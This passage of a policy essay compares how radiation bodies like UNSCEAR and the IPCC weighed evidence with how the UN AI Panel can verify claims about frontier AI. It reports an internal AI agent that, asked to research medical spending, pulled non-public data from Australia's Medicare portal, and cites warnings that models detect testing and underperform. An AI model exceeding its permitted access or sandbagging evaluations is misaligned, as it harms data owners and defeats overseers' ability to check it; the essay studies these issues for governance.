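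The published record contradicts at least one of Brown's own claims. She writes that 79 percent of Marshall Islands children exposed to fallout before age ten developed thyroid cancer, and that the studies were still secret in 1991. But American doctors had described the islanders' thyroid growths in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1966, and most of the growths were benign.

Brown's claims about Soviet secrecy and childhood thyroid cancers are well supported. Outside pathologists examined tissue in Minsk in 1992 and agreed with the Belarusian diagnoses, and the UN bodies accepted them within a few years. The evidence for a broad rise in other diseases is much weaker. UNSCEAR had good reason to distrust studies without reliable doses or comparison groups, but Soviet secrecy partly caused those gaps. In *Chernobyl's hidden legacy* (2017), Brown asked scientists to re-examine the Soviet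 evidence, which seems reasonable whatever they would find.

The thyroid dispute ended because the evidence was physical and could be sent to researchers elsewhere. Since 1998 an international tissue bank has collected thyroid samples from people exposed as children, and a group of pathologists from several countries agrees on each diagnosis. Researchers elsewhere can apply for the material. Even a complete table of diagnoses from a government ministry would not have persuaded sceptics in the same way.

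### Operator and government figures at Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and damaged 95 percent of the region's radiation monitoring stations. The government and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), set up temporary stations but gave no estimates of how much radioactive material had been released for two weeks. Many people were unlikely to believe TEPCO because it had admitted in 2002 to falsifying inspection records.

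Outsiders could soon check how far the radioactivity had spread. The organisation that watches for violations of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs 80 stations that sample the air, and one of them, at Takasaki in Japan, detected iodine-131 and caesium-137 a day after the accident. Within three days the material had reached stations in eastern Russia and on the American west coast. All states that have signed the treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, receive the network's data, so nobody has to rely on one government's stations the way UNSCEAR largely did in 1958.

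Inside Japan, volunteers in a project called Safecast built their own Geiger counters and published 45 million measurements over four years. On the whole, their measurements support the official readings of radiation outdoors. Activists pointed to differences of up to 30 percent between the two, but instruments at different heights or with different calibrations can easily disagree by that much, and radiation from an accident often varies many times over within a few kilometres (Konoplia found 10- to 20-fold differences in Belarus).

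Doses inside people's bodies were harder to check later, because iodine-131 loses half its activity every eight days. Soviet teams measured the thyroids of several hundred thousand people in the weeks after Chernobyl. After Fukushima, a Japanese survey measured 1,080 children in late March 2011. UNSCEAR had to estimate most other thyroid doses from models, and later access to records cannot make up for the missing measurements.

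For plant workers, UNSCEAR relied on records from TEPCO and its contractors but recalculated a sample of the doses. It found that the assessments had left out some short-lived forms of iodine, so internal doses could have been about a fifth too low. A panel can therefore do useful checks with an operator's own data, although recalculating doses could not have revealed that a worker had left his dosimeter in a locker.

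### What the companies know

Companies that develop frontier models are in roughly the position of TEPCO and the Soviet health ministry combined. They hold the training data, usage records, internal test results and unreleased models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that companies largely design the tests of their own products. The panel concludes that without independent testing like that of medicines or aircraft, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill".

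The AI Panel synthesises published work, so it is one step further from the evidence than UNSCEAR was. An UNSCEAR delegate could ask a national laboratory to measure radioactivity in the rain, but an AI Panel member who doubts a company's result can look for another publication, which may not exist.

Some leading companies now hold back models that exceed risk thresholds they have set themselves. The panel notes that nobody outside the companies verifies these thresholds. If a company says its new model is too dangerous to release, a rival government can't tell whether the model is dangerous, the company is advertising the model's power, or both.

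The panel could help readers by stating, for each important finding, who produced the underlying data and whether outsiders could repeat the work. This would take little effort, and readers could then give less weight to a company's good news than to its bad news.

### The Medicare breach

One case from 2026 shows how long a government can remain unaware of an AI incident in its own systems. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament gave the dates, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

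| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
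| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials know | 92 |

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI apparently did not know about the incident for weeks, and found it only when it reviewed what Information Age reports as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

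The breach resembles fallout in one respect, because it took place on a server that the Australian government controlled. Government staff could examine the server, and they confirmed the weakness. But nobody was watching for such an intrusion in June, and even with a good log, staff might not have been able to tell that an OpenAI model was responsible. Like the Irish weather service in 1957, Australia had evidence on its own territory that it had not recognised.

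OpenAI's email to the Australians admitted a breach by its own agent, which is credible because the company had nothing obvious to gain from inventing one. The email also said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information. That claim suited the company, and outsiders would need the full records from both the agent and the server to confirm it.

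Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes his government's plan for a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents rapidly. The government published 18 recommendations from an official review but withheld the review itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Other governments therefore know how Australia plans to respond, but they can't check the findings behind the response.

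### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitments. This account comes from a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

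Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In August, reporters had used the same method on more than 80 papers and patents and found that military researchers were training systems on American outputs, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Like the search through Soviet ecology journals for the Urals accident, this method can show that something happened but not on what scale, and it stops working once the researchers stop publishing.

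The documents establish that Chinese developers use distillation, but not how much difference it makes. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that it is only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Even complete access to the data might not settle how much distillation contributes to a model's performance. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test. Adding distilled answers to its training raises the score to 72, better engineering alone raises it to 74, and both together raise it to 80. Distillation adds 12 of the 20 points if it comes first but only 6 if it comes second, because the two improvements partly overlap. An American official could truthfully attribute 60 percent of the gain to distillation, and a Chinese developer could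 truthfully attribute 30 percent.

To reach that disagreement, someone would first need to train the model several times with and without the distilled answers, which requires the Chinese company's data and a lot of computing power. American companies hold other evidence, the logs of who asked their models for what. Each side has a reason to keep its evidence to itself. The AI Panel could fairly report that distillation is common and useful, but for now it could not say how much of the gap distillation has closed.

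### Substitutes for fallout

Nothing from a frontier model drifts over the border to be caught on sticky film. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and engineers can estimate its computing power from the cooling equipment, but this reveals little about how a model behaves. Other sources of evidence would each let a rival state verify something:

| Source of evidence | What a rival state could verify | What it would have to take on trust |
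|---|---|---|
| Tests of public models | What the released version can do | Unreleased versions, and whether the model behaves the same outside the test |
| Open-weight models | Abilities, and how easily safeguards come off | Training data, and any stronger model the company keeps closed |
| Government evaluation institutes | Results on models it can also run | Results from privileged access |
| Incident reports | Incidents that left traces in its own systems | How many incidents nobody reported |
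| Auditors hired by companies | Very little, unless they publish | Nearly everything |

Anyone who can use a public model can test it, and each government can keep its own questions secret so that no company can train a model on the answers. Such tests can prove that a model has an ability, but they are weaker evidence that it lacks one. If a model refuses a dangerous request 300 times out of 300, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that it complies less than 1 percent of the time, but only for requests like those, and a cleverer user may find another way of asking. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warns that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and could then underperform, whether or not they were instructed to. The agent that breached the Medicare portal was not a public model, so no test of a public version would have covered it.

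Of everything on the list, open-weight models are the most like fallout in how rivals can check them. The company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and anyone with enough computing power can run them. Two hostile governments can confirm that they have identical files, run the same tests and compare results, much as two laboratories can divide a soil sample. The company can't alter the model between tests or see who is testing it. In 2025 the American government's evaluation centre published an unflattering assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek had released the weights, Chinese scientists could repeat the tests and point out any errors.

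This openness also lets criminals download the weights and train the safeguards away, and the developer can't stop them. Openness also helps the United States more than China, because Americans can inspect Alibaba's and DeepSeek's open models closely, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models closed. A government that found a dangerous ability in an open model would still not know what its rival's withheld models could do.

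Government evaluation institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere sometimes test closed models before release, by agreement with the companies. Under its new plans, Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out independent assessments too. An institute could also study a closed model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but the AI Panel says outsiders can do this only if companies give them deeper access. Such an institute can reassure its own government. A rival government has to rely on the institute's report, and has about as little reason to trust it as Moscow had to trust the Atomic Energy Commission. It would have more reason if the institute also tested open models with the same methods and others got the same results when they repeated the tests.

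Incident reports cover what models do outside the laboratory. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep public databases, and EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Australian review recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in the incident-tracking blog Bot Mutiny's post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Counting reports can mislead, because a country with many reports may be more honest about its incidents than its rival.

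The duty to report works best when hiding an incident is likely to fail. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company 10 million dollars in fines and lost business, and that being caught hiding it costs 50 million. A company that cares only about money will report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. If a state tried to hide a reactor accident today, detectors in neighbouring countries would very probably reveal it. The chance of discovering an AI agent's intrusion may be small. Governments could encourage companies to report intrusions by monitoring their own servers better and by increasing the penalty for hiding them.

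The newest proposal comes from the companies and the White House. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord behind the pledges as telling companies to "police yourselves". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments she lists requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

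An auditor with full access could learn far more than any outside tester, including about unreleased models and incidents like the Medicare breach. This would help the company's board and perhaps the American public. But Beijing would see an American company paying an auditor it chose, under an agreement with the American president. To persuade a rival, the companies could let technicians from several countries run agreed tests on a closed model on company premises and leave with only the scores. Chinese companies would have to accept the same visitors, and neither government has much experience of allowing such visits.

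## Who approves the text

In UNSCEAR, the delegations of the member states decide which sentences go into the report, while in the AI Panel the forty experts do. A delegate can keep out a well-supported finding without disputing it, just by saying that the wording isn't quite ready.

### What counts as agreement

A unanimous decision requires every member to say yes, while a majority vote requires only more yeses than noes. Diplomats often prefer a third method, in which the chair asks whether anyone objects and declares the text adopted if nobody does. Members may stay silent because they agree, or because they dislike the text but don't think it's worth objecting.

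Consensus here means broad agreement that a group reaches after trying to answer its members' serious objections, though a few members may still disagree. The UN uses the word to mean that no one objects, and scientists use it for what most specialists believe, so readers may expect quite different things from a "consensus report".

The approval rule matters more as a group grows. Suppose a sentence is true and definite, and each member independently has a 2 percent chance of objecting to it for reasons unrelated to the evidence. If a single objection removes the sentence, it survives 74 percent of the time in a group of 15, 45 percent in a group of 40 and 13 percent in a group of 100. Under majority voting it would almost always survive. In practice the decline is less steep because governments tend to object in blocs, and delegates more often soften a sentence than delete it. Even so, if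 any member can block a sentence, the text can include only what the most sensitive member will accept.

### The Soviet proposal of 1958

The fight over UNSCEAR's first full report began before the report was finished. On 7 November 1957 the Czechoslovak delegate, Mr. David, spoke at length to the General Assembly's First Committee about the science of fallout. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 894th Meeting* (1957), he said strontium from past explosions would keep coming down in growing amounts until about 1980, even if all tests stopped at once. He cited an estimate by British atomic scientists that the tests so far had put 50,000 people in serious danger of bone cancer. He called for an immediate and unconditional end to testing, and for a world scientific conference on radiation by early 1959.

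The American delegate, Mr. Wadsworth, replied that the UN was already acting. He said that UNSCEAR consisted of eminent scientists from fifteen countries and that the United States had sent it more than thirty reports. David had argued as if a decision about weapons followed from biology, and Wadsworth answered the biology by pointing out that a committee existed.

By the time the committee met in June 1958 to complete its report, the politics had shifted in Moscow's favour. The Soviet Union had finished a large series of tests and announced on 31 March that it was suspending testing. The United States had begun a new series in the Pacific in April, and Britain had exploded a bomb there the same month. A call that summer for an immediate end to testing would have embarrassed the United States and Britain and required very little of the Soviet Union.

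The Soviet delegation asked the committee to conclude that the physical and biological data in the report called for an immediate end to nuclear tests. The majority voted against this. The committee instead described fallout as a growing addition to radiation worldwide, with new and largely unknown hazards that the people exposed cannot control. It concluded that any step that reduces people's exposure will benefit their health. These steps include avoiding unnecessary exposure from medicine, industry and other peaceful uses, and ending contamination from nuclear explosions. The committee added that controlling these sources involved national and international decisions outside its work. It also printed the Soviet disagreement in the report.

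Although the two versions are logically similar, their political implications are very different. "The tests should end" follows from "ending fallout would benefit health" only if no military advantage is worth the harm. Many people believed this, but a specialist in bone cancer was no better qualified than anyone else to judge it. The Soviet sentence implied that the data alone justified ending the tests, and the majority was right to reject it.

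The adopted text was not neutral either. It listed bomb tests alongside X-rays, much as Britain had wanted in 1955, although an X-ray usually benefits the patient, while a child drinking contaminated milk gains nothing from the exposure. The remark about people who cannot control their exposure partly offsets this.

### Whether the printed dissent did harm

When a report prints a disagreement, each side can quote it. A Soviet newspaper could tell its readers that the West had blocked the obvious conclusion, and an American one could say that Moscow had tried to turn a scientific report into propaganda. People who saw only the headlines might well have concluded that the scientists disagreed about whether fallout was dangerous.

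On balance, though, the dissent probably made the report more credible. It concerned what governments should do, not how much strontium had landed where, so a careful reader could see where the disagreement stopped. It also showed that a delegation could reject a sentence and say so in public, which made the Soviet delegation's acceptance of the rest of the report more believable.

American and British agreement was the most informative. The United States was exploding bombs that same month and Britain resumed its tests in August, yet both delegations accepted a text saying that an end to fallout would benefit human health. Soviet support for ending the tests was much less informative, since the Soviet Union would have given it whatever the data showed. If the majority had adopted the Soviet sentence, the United States and Britain would presumably have written the dissent, and the call to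 stop testing would have been signed only by states with little to lose from it.

Although the committee refused to recommend anything, its report was still useful to opponents of nuclear testing. When the UN General Assembly took up the question of ending the tests that autumn, delegates cited the report as one of the reasons for urgency, according to the Assembly's records.

### Four procedures

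The AI Panel and the IPCC approve their texts in almost opposite ways, though the two are often compared (United Nations University, 2025). UNSCEAR and the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio also chairs, fall between them.

| Body | Who writes | Who can stop a sentence | What happens to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | Secretariat and consultants | The delegations of the member states | Delegates normally settle it in private; in 1958 the committee printed it |
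| IPCC summaries | Scientists | In practice, almost any government | Delegates bargain over the wording; a government may ask to have its view recorded |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts under a chair | The writers and the chair | The report can note dissenting views |
| AI Panel | Its forty members | A majority of members, but no single one | A member can state a disagreement at the end of the report |

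UNSCEAR's delegates answer to governments, but most are specialists who can argue about a dose estimate on its merits. At the IPCC, scientists write a long report, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then go through a short summary for policymakers sentence by sentence, with the scientists in the room. This line-by-line approval applies only to the summary, while governments accept the long report as a whole.

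The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying report, but they can't force governments to keep a sentence. Line-by-line approval therefore guards much better against false statements than against omissions. If Saudi Arabia and an island state threatened by rising seas have both approved a sentence about oil, readers have excellent reason to believe it, but they can't conclude anything from the absence of a sentence.

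States can comment on the International AI Safety Report but cannot veto it. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the secretariat collects comments from the advisers nominated by states and coordinates the resulting edits. The chair makes the final decision on who writes the report. If members disagree, the chair and secretariat try to reach a consensus, and the report can note any remaining dissent, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel* (2024). The writers are also supposed to explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree, because the writers may agree with one another on a question that divides their profession.

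### What governments removed in Berlin

In April 2014 government delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on ways to limit climate change. The scientists' draft sorted countries into four income groups, which showed that upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China, had produced most of the recent growth in emissions.

The 1992 UN climate treaty divides countries into developed and developing ones rather than by income, and asks more of the developed. Governments were due to negotiate a new agreement in Paris the following year, and some feared that income groups in an official summary would become the basis for new obligations. They objected, and the figures that used the groups were removed from the summary, along with the text about them. The material stayed in the longer technical summary and the chapters, which few ministers read.

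Delegates also cut the passage on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to lead the chapter it was based on, wrote to the heads of the working group soon afterwards. He said delegates had removed nearly three quarters of the text because they would approve only what made no government uncomfortable. He thought they had a conflict of interest, since they were editing an assessment of climate agreements while negotiating one. He also stressed that the chapter itself was intact.

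Other scientists who had worked on the report disagreed about what had gone wrong. In *Science* that July, David Victor and two co-authors treated the deletions as a failure of the approval process, though they also wanted researchers to find better ways to classify countries. Navroz Dubash and two others were more sympathetic to the governments. They argued that any grouping of countries has political implications, even if the data are sound, and that the objections were more than censorship.

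Dubash and his co-authors have a point, because no fact of nature puts Brazil in the same group as China. But the summary could have informed readers better by showing the same emissions under both groupings and letting governments argue about which was fairer. Deleting the figures protected a negotiating position without showing readers the weakness of income groups.

Line-by-line approval would probably also have weakened some of the AI Panel's material, such as its figures on the American and Chinese shares of computing power. An American delegate might have asked to add energy supply, a Chinese delegate to remove the figures for clusters, and a third delegate to avoid naming countries at all. The approved text would then have said only that computing power is unevenly distributed.

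### Ownership, dilution and delay

In return for these losses, word-by-word approval gives governments a summary that is harder to disown and that their negotiators can quote to one another without first arguing about whether it is true. Oweke writes that the UN's climate and biodiversity panels have at times balanced political legitimacy with scientific credibility, which can lead to collective action. On both panels, governments help define the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries.

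One drawback of government approval is that it takes time. According to Oweke, the climate panel takes six to seven years over each cycle of reports and the biodiversity panel about three, and approval at the climate panel has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

Governments now disagree even about when the IPCC should finish its next main reports. Many, including those of the European Union and small island states, want them in time for the UN's 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, have resisted that schedule, partly on the grounds that scientists in developing countries need more time to contribute. Governments failed to settle the dispute at four meetings between January 2024 and October 2025. A state that wants less evidence available for the 2028 review doesn't need to dispute any finding if it can delay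 the report.

The AI Panel must report every year, so it has little time for a long approval process. At the doubling rate the panel cites for software tasks, AI systems could handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long at the end of a six-month approval process as at the start. Over a six-year cycle, the length of those tasks would double at least ten times.

Even the fast route left gaps in the report. According to the United Nations, Maria Ressa told reporters on 1 July that the panel had written its preliminary report in about a month and a half, with figures running through May. In June, after the figures ended but before the launch, an American export-control directive made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days.

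Both government approval and expert review slow the IPCC. Its 2021 report on the physical science drew more than 78,000 review comments, and answering them takes years but catches mistakes. The AI Panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after its preliminary report. An annual panel that has to save time would do better to skip government approval and keep a shorter expert review.

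### Two proposals for the AI Panel

People who advised on the AI Panel's design had disagreed about how much power governments should have over its text. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues proposed keeping governments out of the yearly report on advanced AI and letting them help with a slower one. Ministers would then have had a report they helped to shape, without holding up the urgent one.

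In a 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Morse, Trager and Lall proposed combining the two functions. An advisory council of 40 states could amend the experts' wording by a two-thirds majority. It would also approve the final report, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not. They acknowledged that the IPCC works differently, but argued that AI raises a wider range of issues than a traditional scientific panel handles. They also pointed out that the General Assembly requires a two-thirds majority on its most important questions.

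A two-thirds majority of 40 is 27 votes, so neither Washington nor Beijing could have blocked a report alone. This would have been a clear improvement on a rule that lets a single government block one. But 14 states acting together could have refused to approve a report. Deleting a sentence would also have taken 27 votes, so the 14 could not have removed one they disliked by themselves, but they could have withheld approval of the whole report until the others agreed to remove it. With a deadline every year, the others would have been tempted to agree.

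The breadth of AI also seems to justify votes on some questions more than on others. Representatives of states are as entitled as anyone to vote on questions of values, such as whether a country should accept more surveillance in return for less crime. But how often a model obeys a dangerous request is a factual question, and a vote by 27 governments can't correct a wrong estimate. A council with power over every sentence would have had power over both kinds of question.

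The Carnegie division suits a fast-moving technology better, but governments lose much of their ownership of the text. They could regain some of it with little effort by sending written comments on a draft by a fixed deadline. The panel would publish these comments alongside its replies. A government that had not commented would find it awkward to complain later, and readers could see when an objection lacked evidence.

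### The rules the AI Panel made for itself

The General Assembly adopted neither proposal. Its resolution gives governments no power to approve the AI Panel's text and doesn't say how the panel's members should approve it. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure, but the AI Panel has to write its own, under two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, and it lets the panel set up working groups.

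*Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the United Nations' record of a meeting with governments on 19 June 2026, gives the fullest description of the resulting rules. Bengio said that members had formed seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and had ranked the groups they wanted to join. Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule but had no more say than other members. Any member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. After meeting for three days in Madrid in April, the members added a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, that met weekly to handle urgent decisions.

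UN staff also helped with the work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists three people from the United Nations University who helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs from various UN bodies. The three took instructions on content from the panel, and the United Nations says its secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Outsiders cannot see how much of the initial wording came from staff, which can matter when forty busy panel members have six weeks for the work.

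At the June meeting, the European Union's delegate asked how the panel settled genuine scientific disagreements and how the report would show them. Bengio answered that members had discussed in Madrid what to do if one of them objected to a statement so strongly that it might hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either sign off on it or refuse. The report would state any refusal at the end, so that no one could veto the majority's view, but nobody refused.

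This is a sensible rule, similar to what UNSCEAR did in 1958. It also makes the report slightly stronger than its own disclaimer suggests, because every member, including the Russian and the two Chinese members, could have dissented in print but did not. The lack of dissent is only weak evidence that they agreed with each sentence, because a member deciding on a whole report may accept a sentence he would have voted against on its own.

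The panel's descriptions of its agreement are harder to reconcile. Bengio told governments that the members sometimes kept to points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed. Less than two weeks later, Ressa told the press that the report was "the minimum we all agree on". The disclaimer refers to a broad consensus and adds that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" was presumably meant to be "unanimous".

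Under Ressa's description, every sentence has forty supporters, but under Bengio's, one sentence may have 39 and the next 25, and the reader can't tell which is which. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made a similar complaint in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a week after the report was published. They pointed out that the panel is supposed to document disagreements as well as consensus but had played down the disagreements. They asked it to publish its threshold for consensus, its treatment of minority positions, summaries of its meetings and its replies to expert feedback.

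Ressa also described the report, on both occasions, as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She reasoned that forty people from different backgrounds who have to agree will move towards the centre and drop the most alarming claims. That is plausible, but the same process also removes the most hopeful claims. Her argument also holds only if the members disagree mainly about how bad things are. Tucker and colleagues think that the report gives too much room to catastrophic risks and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. Readers who agree with them won't accept the report as a floor.

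Publishing full records of who said what in the panel's disagreements would help readers judge the text, but it would also help a government or an employer identify a member who had annoyed it. Ressa told governments that the panel protects itself from interference through confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can see its meetings and documents.

The panel could get most of the benefit without naming members. For a contested finding, it could print how many members accepted the wording, how many did not, and the minority's reasons in a few sentences. Members who wanted to sign their dissent could do so. Readers would miss the especially useful fact that a particular Chinese or American expert had accepted an awkward sentence, but they would learn how many members doubted it and why. Ressa said in June that putting forty brilliant people together "makes disagreement more precise".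 Those disagreements would be useful to governments, but so far they have stayed inside the panel.

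## How conclusions are framed

Once the members of a panel agree on the facts, they still have to decide how to word them. Framing is the choice among true descriptions that lead readers to different judgements. For example, a surgeon can tell patients that 90 percent of people survive an operation or that 10 percent die, and more patients agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate.

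If an official reports half the real radiation dose, whether by mistake or on purpose, a rival with good measurements can show that the figure is wrong. But measurements can't refute a true description, however it is framed. A state that can't get away with false figures therefore has reason to fight over how conclusions are worded instead.

In 1957, early in the dispute over fallout, a committee of the Federation of American Scientists found little disagreement about the basic quantities. But people described the hazard as negligible or as alarming, and the committee called both descriptions oversimplified.

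### One dose, several numbers

Suppose that some activity gives 1 mSv to each of 3 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1960. At a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, each person's added risk is 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000. The collective dose is 3 million person-sieverts, and 5 percent of that is 150,000 deaths. If a fifth of all people die of cancer anyway, there are at least five accurate ways to report the result:

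| Description | Figure |
|---|---|
| Added risk for each person | 1 in 20,000 |
| Deaths in all | 150,000 |
| Each person's risk of dying of cancer | Rises from 20% to 20.005% |
| Increase in the number of cancer deaths | 0.025% |
| Comparison with natural radiation | About five months' worth |

The state responsible would probably cite the last row, and its opponents would cite the second. Someone wondering whether to worry about her own health mainly needs the first row. A government deciding whether to allow the activity also needs the total, because a tiny risk can still kill many people if enough people are exposed to it.

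The total depends on more assumptions than it appears to, the most important being the linear no-threshold model. It also assumes that the 5 percent figure holds for doses spread over years and for people whose ages, diets and other illnesses differ from those of the people researchers studied, and that cancer treatment will not improve much in the meantime.

If risk is proportional to dose, the total number of deaths doesn't depend on how the dose is distributed. Thirty million people who each receive 100 mSv have the same collective dose as 3 billion who each receive 1 mSv, and the same 150,000 deaths. But a reader who sees only the total can't tell that each person in the first group runs a much higher risk, 1 in 200, or that the evidence for harm is much better at 100 mSv than at 1 mSv.

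The shape of the curve matters enormously. Suppose that several models all give a 5 percent risk at one sievert but differ below that:

| Model | Risk at 1 mSv | Deaths among 3 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: risk is proportional to dose | 1 in 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Linear-quadratic, with each part giving half the risk at one sievert | About 1 in 40,000 | About 75,000 |
| Pure quadratic: risk is proportional to the square of the dose | 1 in 20 million | 150 |
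| Threshold that nobody's dose reaches | None | 0 |

An American scientific committee faced this problem in *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation*, a 1980 report for the Environmental Protection Agency. One member, Edward Radford, favoured the linear model, and another, Harald Rossi, favoured the pure quadratic one. The committee included both views and explained that officials whose values called for caution could use the linear estimates, while those who wanted the scientists' best judgement could use the linear-quadratic ones. This left the value judgement to the officials and made their choice visible to everyone.

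### Fallout beside natural radiation in 1958

UNSCEAR's first report, in 1958, ended with estimates of the harm from different sources of radiation. India's delegate called them the first such estimates in an international document. Nobody knew whether there was a threshold dose below which radiation didn't cause leukaemia, so the scientists considered both possibilities.

A working paper from the same summer shows how many choices went into such an estimate. The UN secretariat and some of the committee's experts wrote the United Nations' *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), which the committee released without having had time to study and accept it. Because debris in the stratosphere comes down over years, the paper counted all the cases that would ever follow from one year of testing, a total that the main report did not give. Without a threshold, and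 with a world population of 3 billion, the leukaemia cases were:

| One year of | If everyone lived on a milk diet | If everyone lived on a rice diet |
|---|---|---|
| Natural radiation | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| Tests at a pace that kept fallout at its 1958 rate | 365 | 2,190 |
| Tests at the average pace of 1954 to 1958 | 820 | 4,920 |

A year of testing would thus cause about 5 percent as many leukaemias as a year of natural radiation, or 72 percent as many, depending on the diet and the pace of testing. Diet matters because cows filter out strontium-90 before it reaches their milk, and rice goes through no such filtering. An American or British official who quoted the figure for milk would have given a fair estimate for his own country but a poor one for much of Asia.

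If radiation is harmless below a threshold dose, only people whose total dose from all sources exceeds it can be harmed, and the paper noted that even most of them would not be. World averages are then of little use, because the harm depends on the few places with the most fallout. The paper did not estimate the number of cases under this assumption. It warned that its other numbers "cannot be said to represent the expected result, not even the likely one", though existing knowledge could not rule them out.

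On the linear assumption, natural radiation also kills people, so "5 percent of natural" means 5 percent of 6,800 cases a year. Natural radiation is a tempting yardstick because everyone lives with it, but the comparison leaves out that three governments could have stopped their tests, while nobody can stop cosmic rays. UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016), a booklet based on UNSCEAR's work, has the same problem. It sets doses beside those from Brazil nuts, flights and CT scans, which helps readers grasp the size of a dose, but people choose those exposures.

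The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958) records how delegates interpreted the same 1958 report when they debated it that December. The Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, said the findings showed that continued testing could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation. That is roughly one case for every 800 people then alive, or about 125,000 cases a year for thirty years. The American delegate, Mr. Barco, stressed that the estimates were tentative and highly uncertain. He praised the report as a guide for doctors, engineers and others who used radiation to benefit mankind, and the record of his speech does not mention bomb tests.

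Of the three speakers, only Sweden's Rolf Sievert, the physicist after whom the unit of dose is named, gave reasons both for and against alarm. He said that new research cast doubt on the straight-line relation between dose and harm, and that the harm from long-term exposure to small amounts of caesium and strontium might prove negligible. He also said that the Swedish public was justifiably concerned, because radioactivity in the upper atmosphere had recently reached five times its previous record.

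American officials later treated UNSCEAR's linear estimate as a ceiling. In *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, the record of a congressional hearing, a witness used it as an "upper limiting case" for the aftermath of a nuclear war. He estimated at most 12,000 leukaemias from strontium-90 among 120 million survivors, and perhaps far fewer. Zorin had used much the same kind of calculation to warn of what could happen.

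### Counting the deaths from Chernobyl

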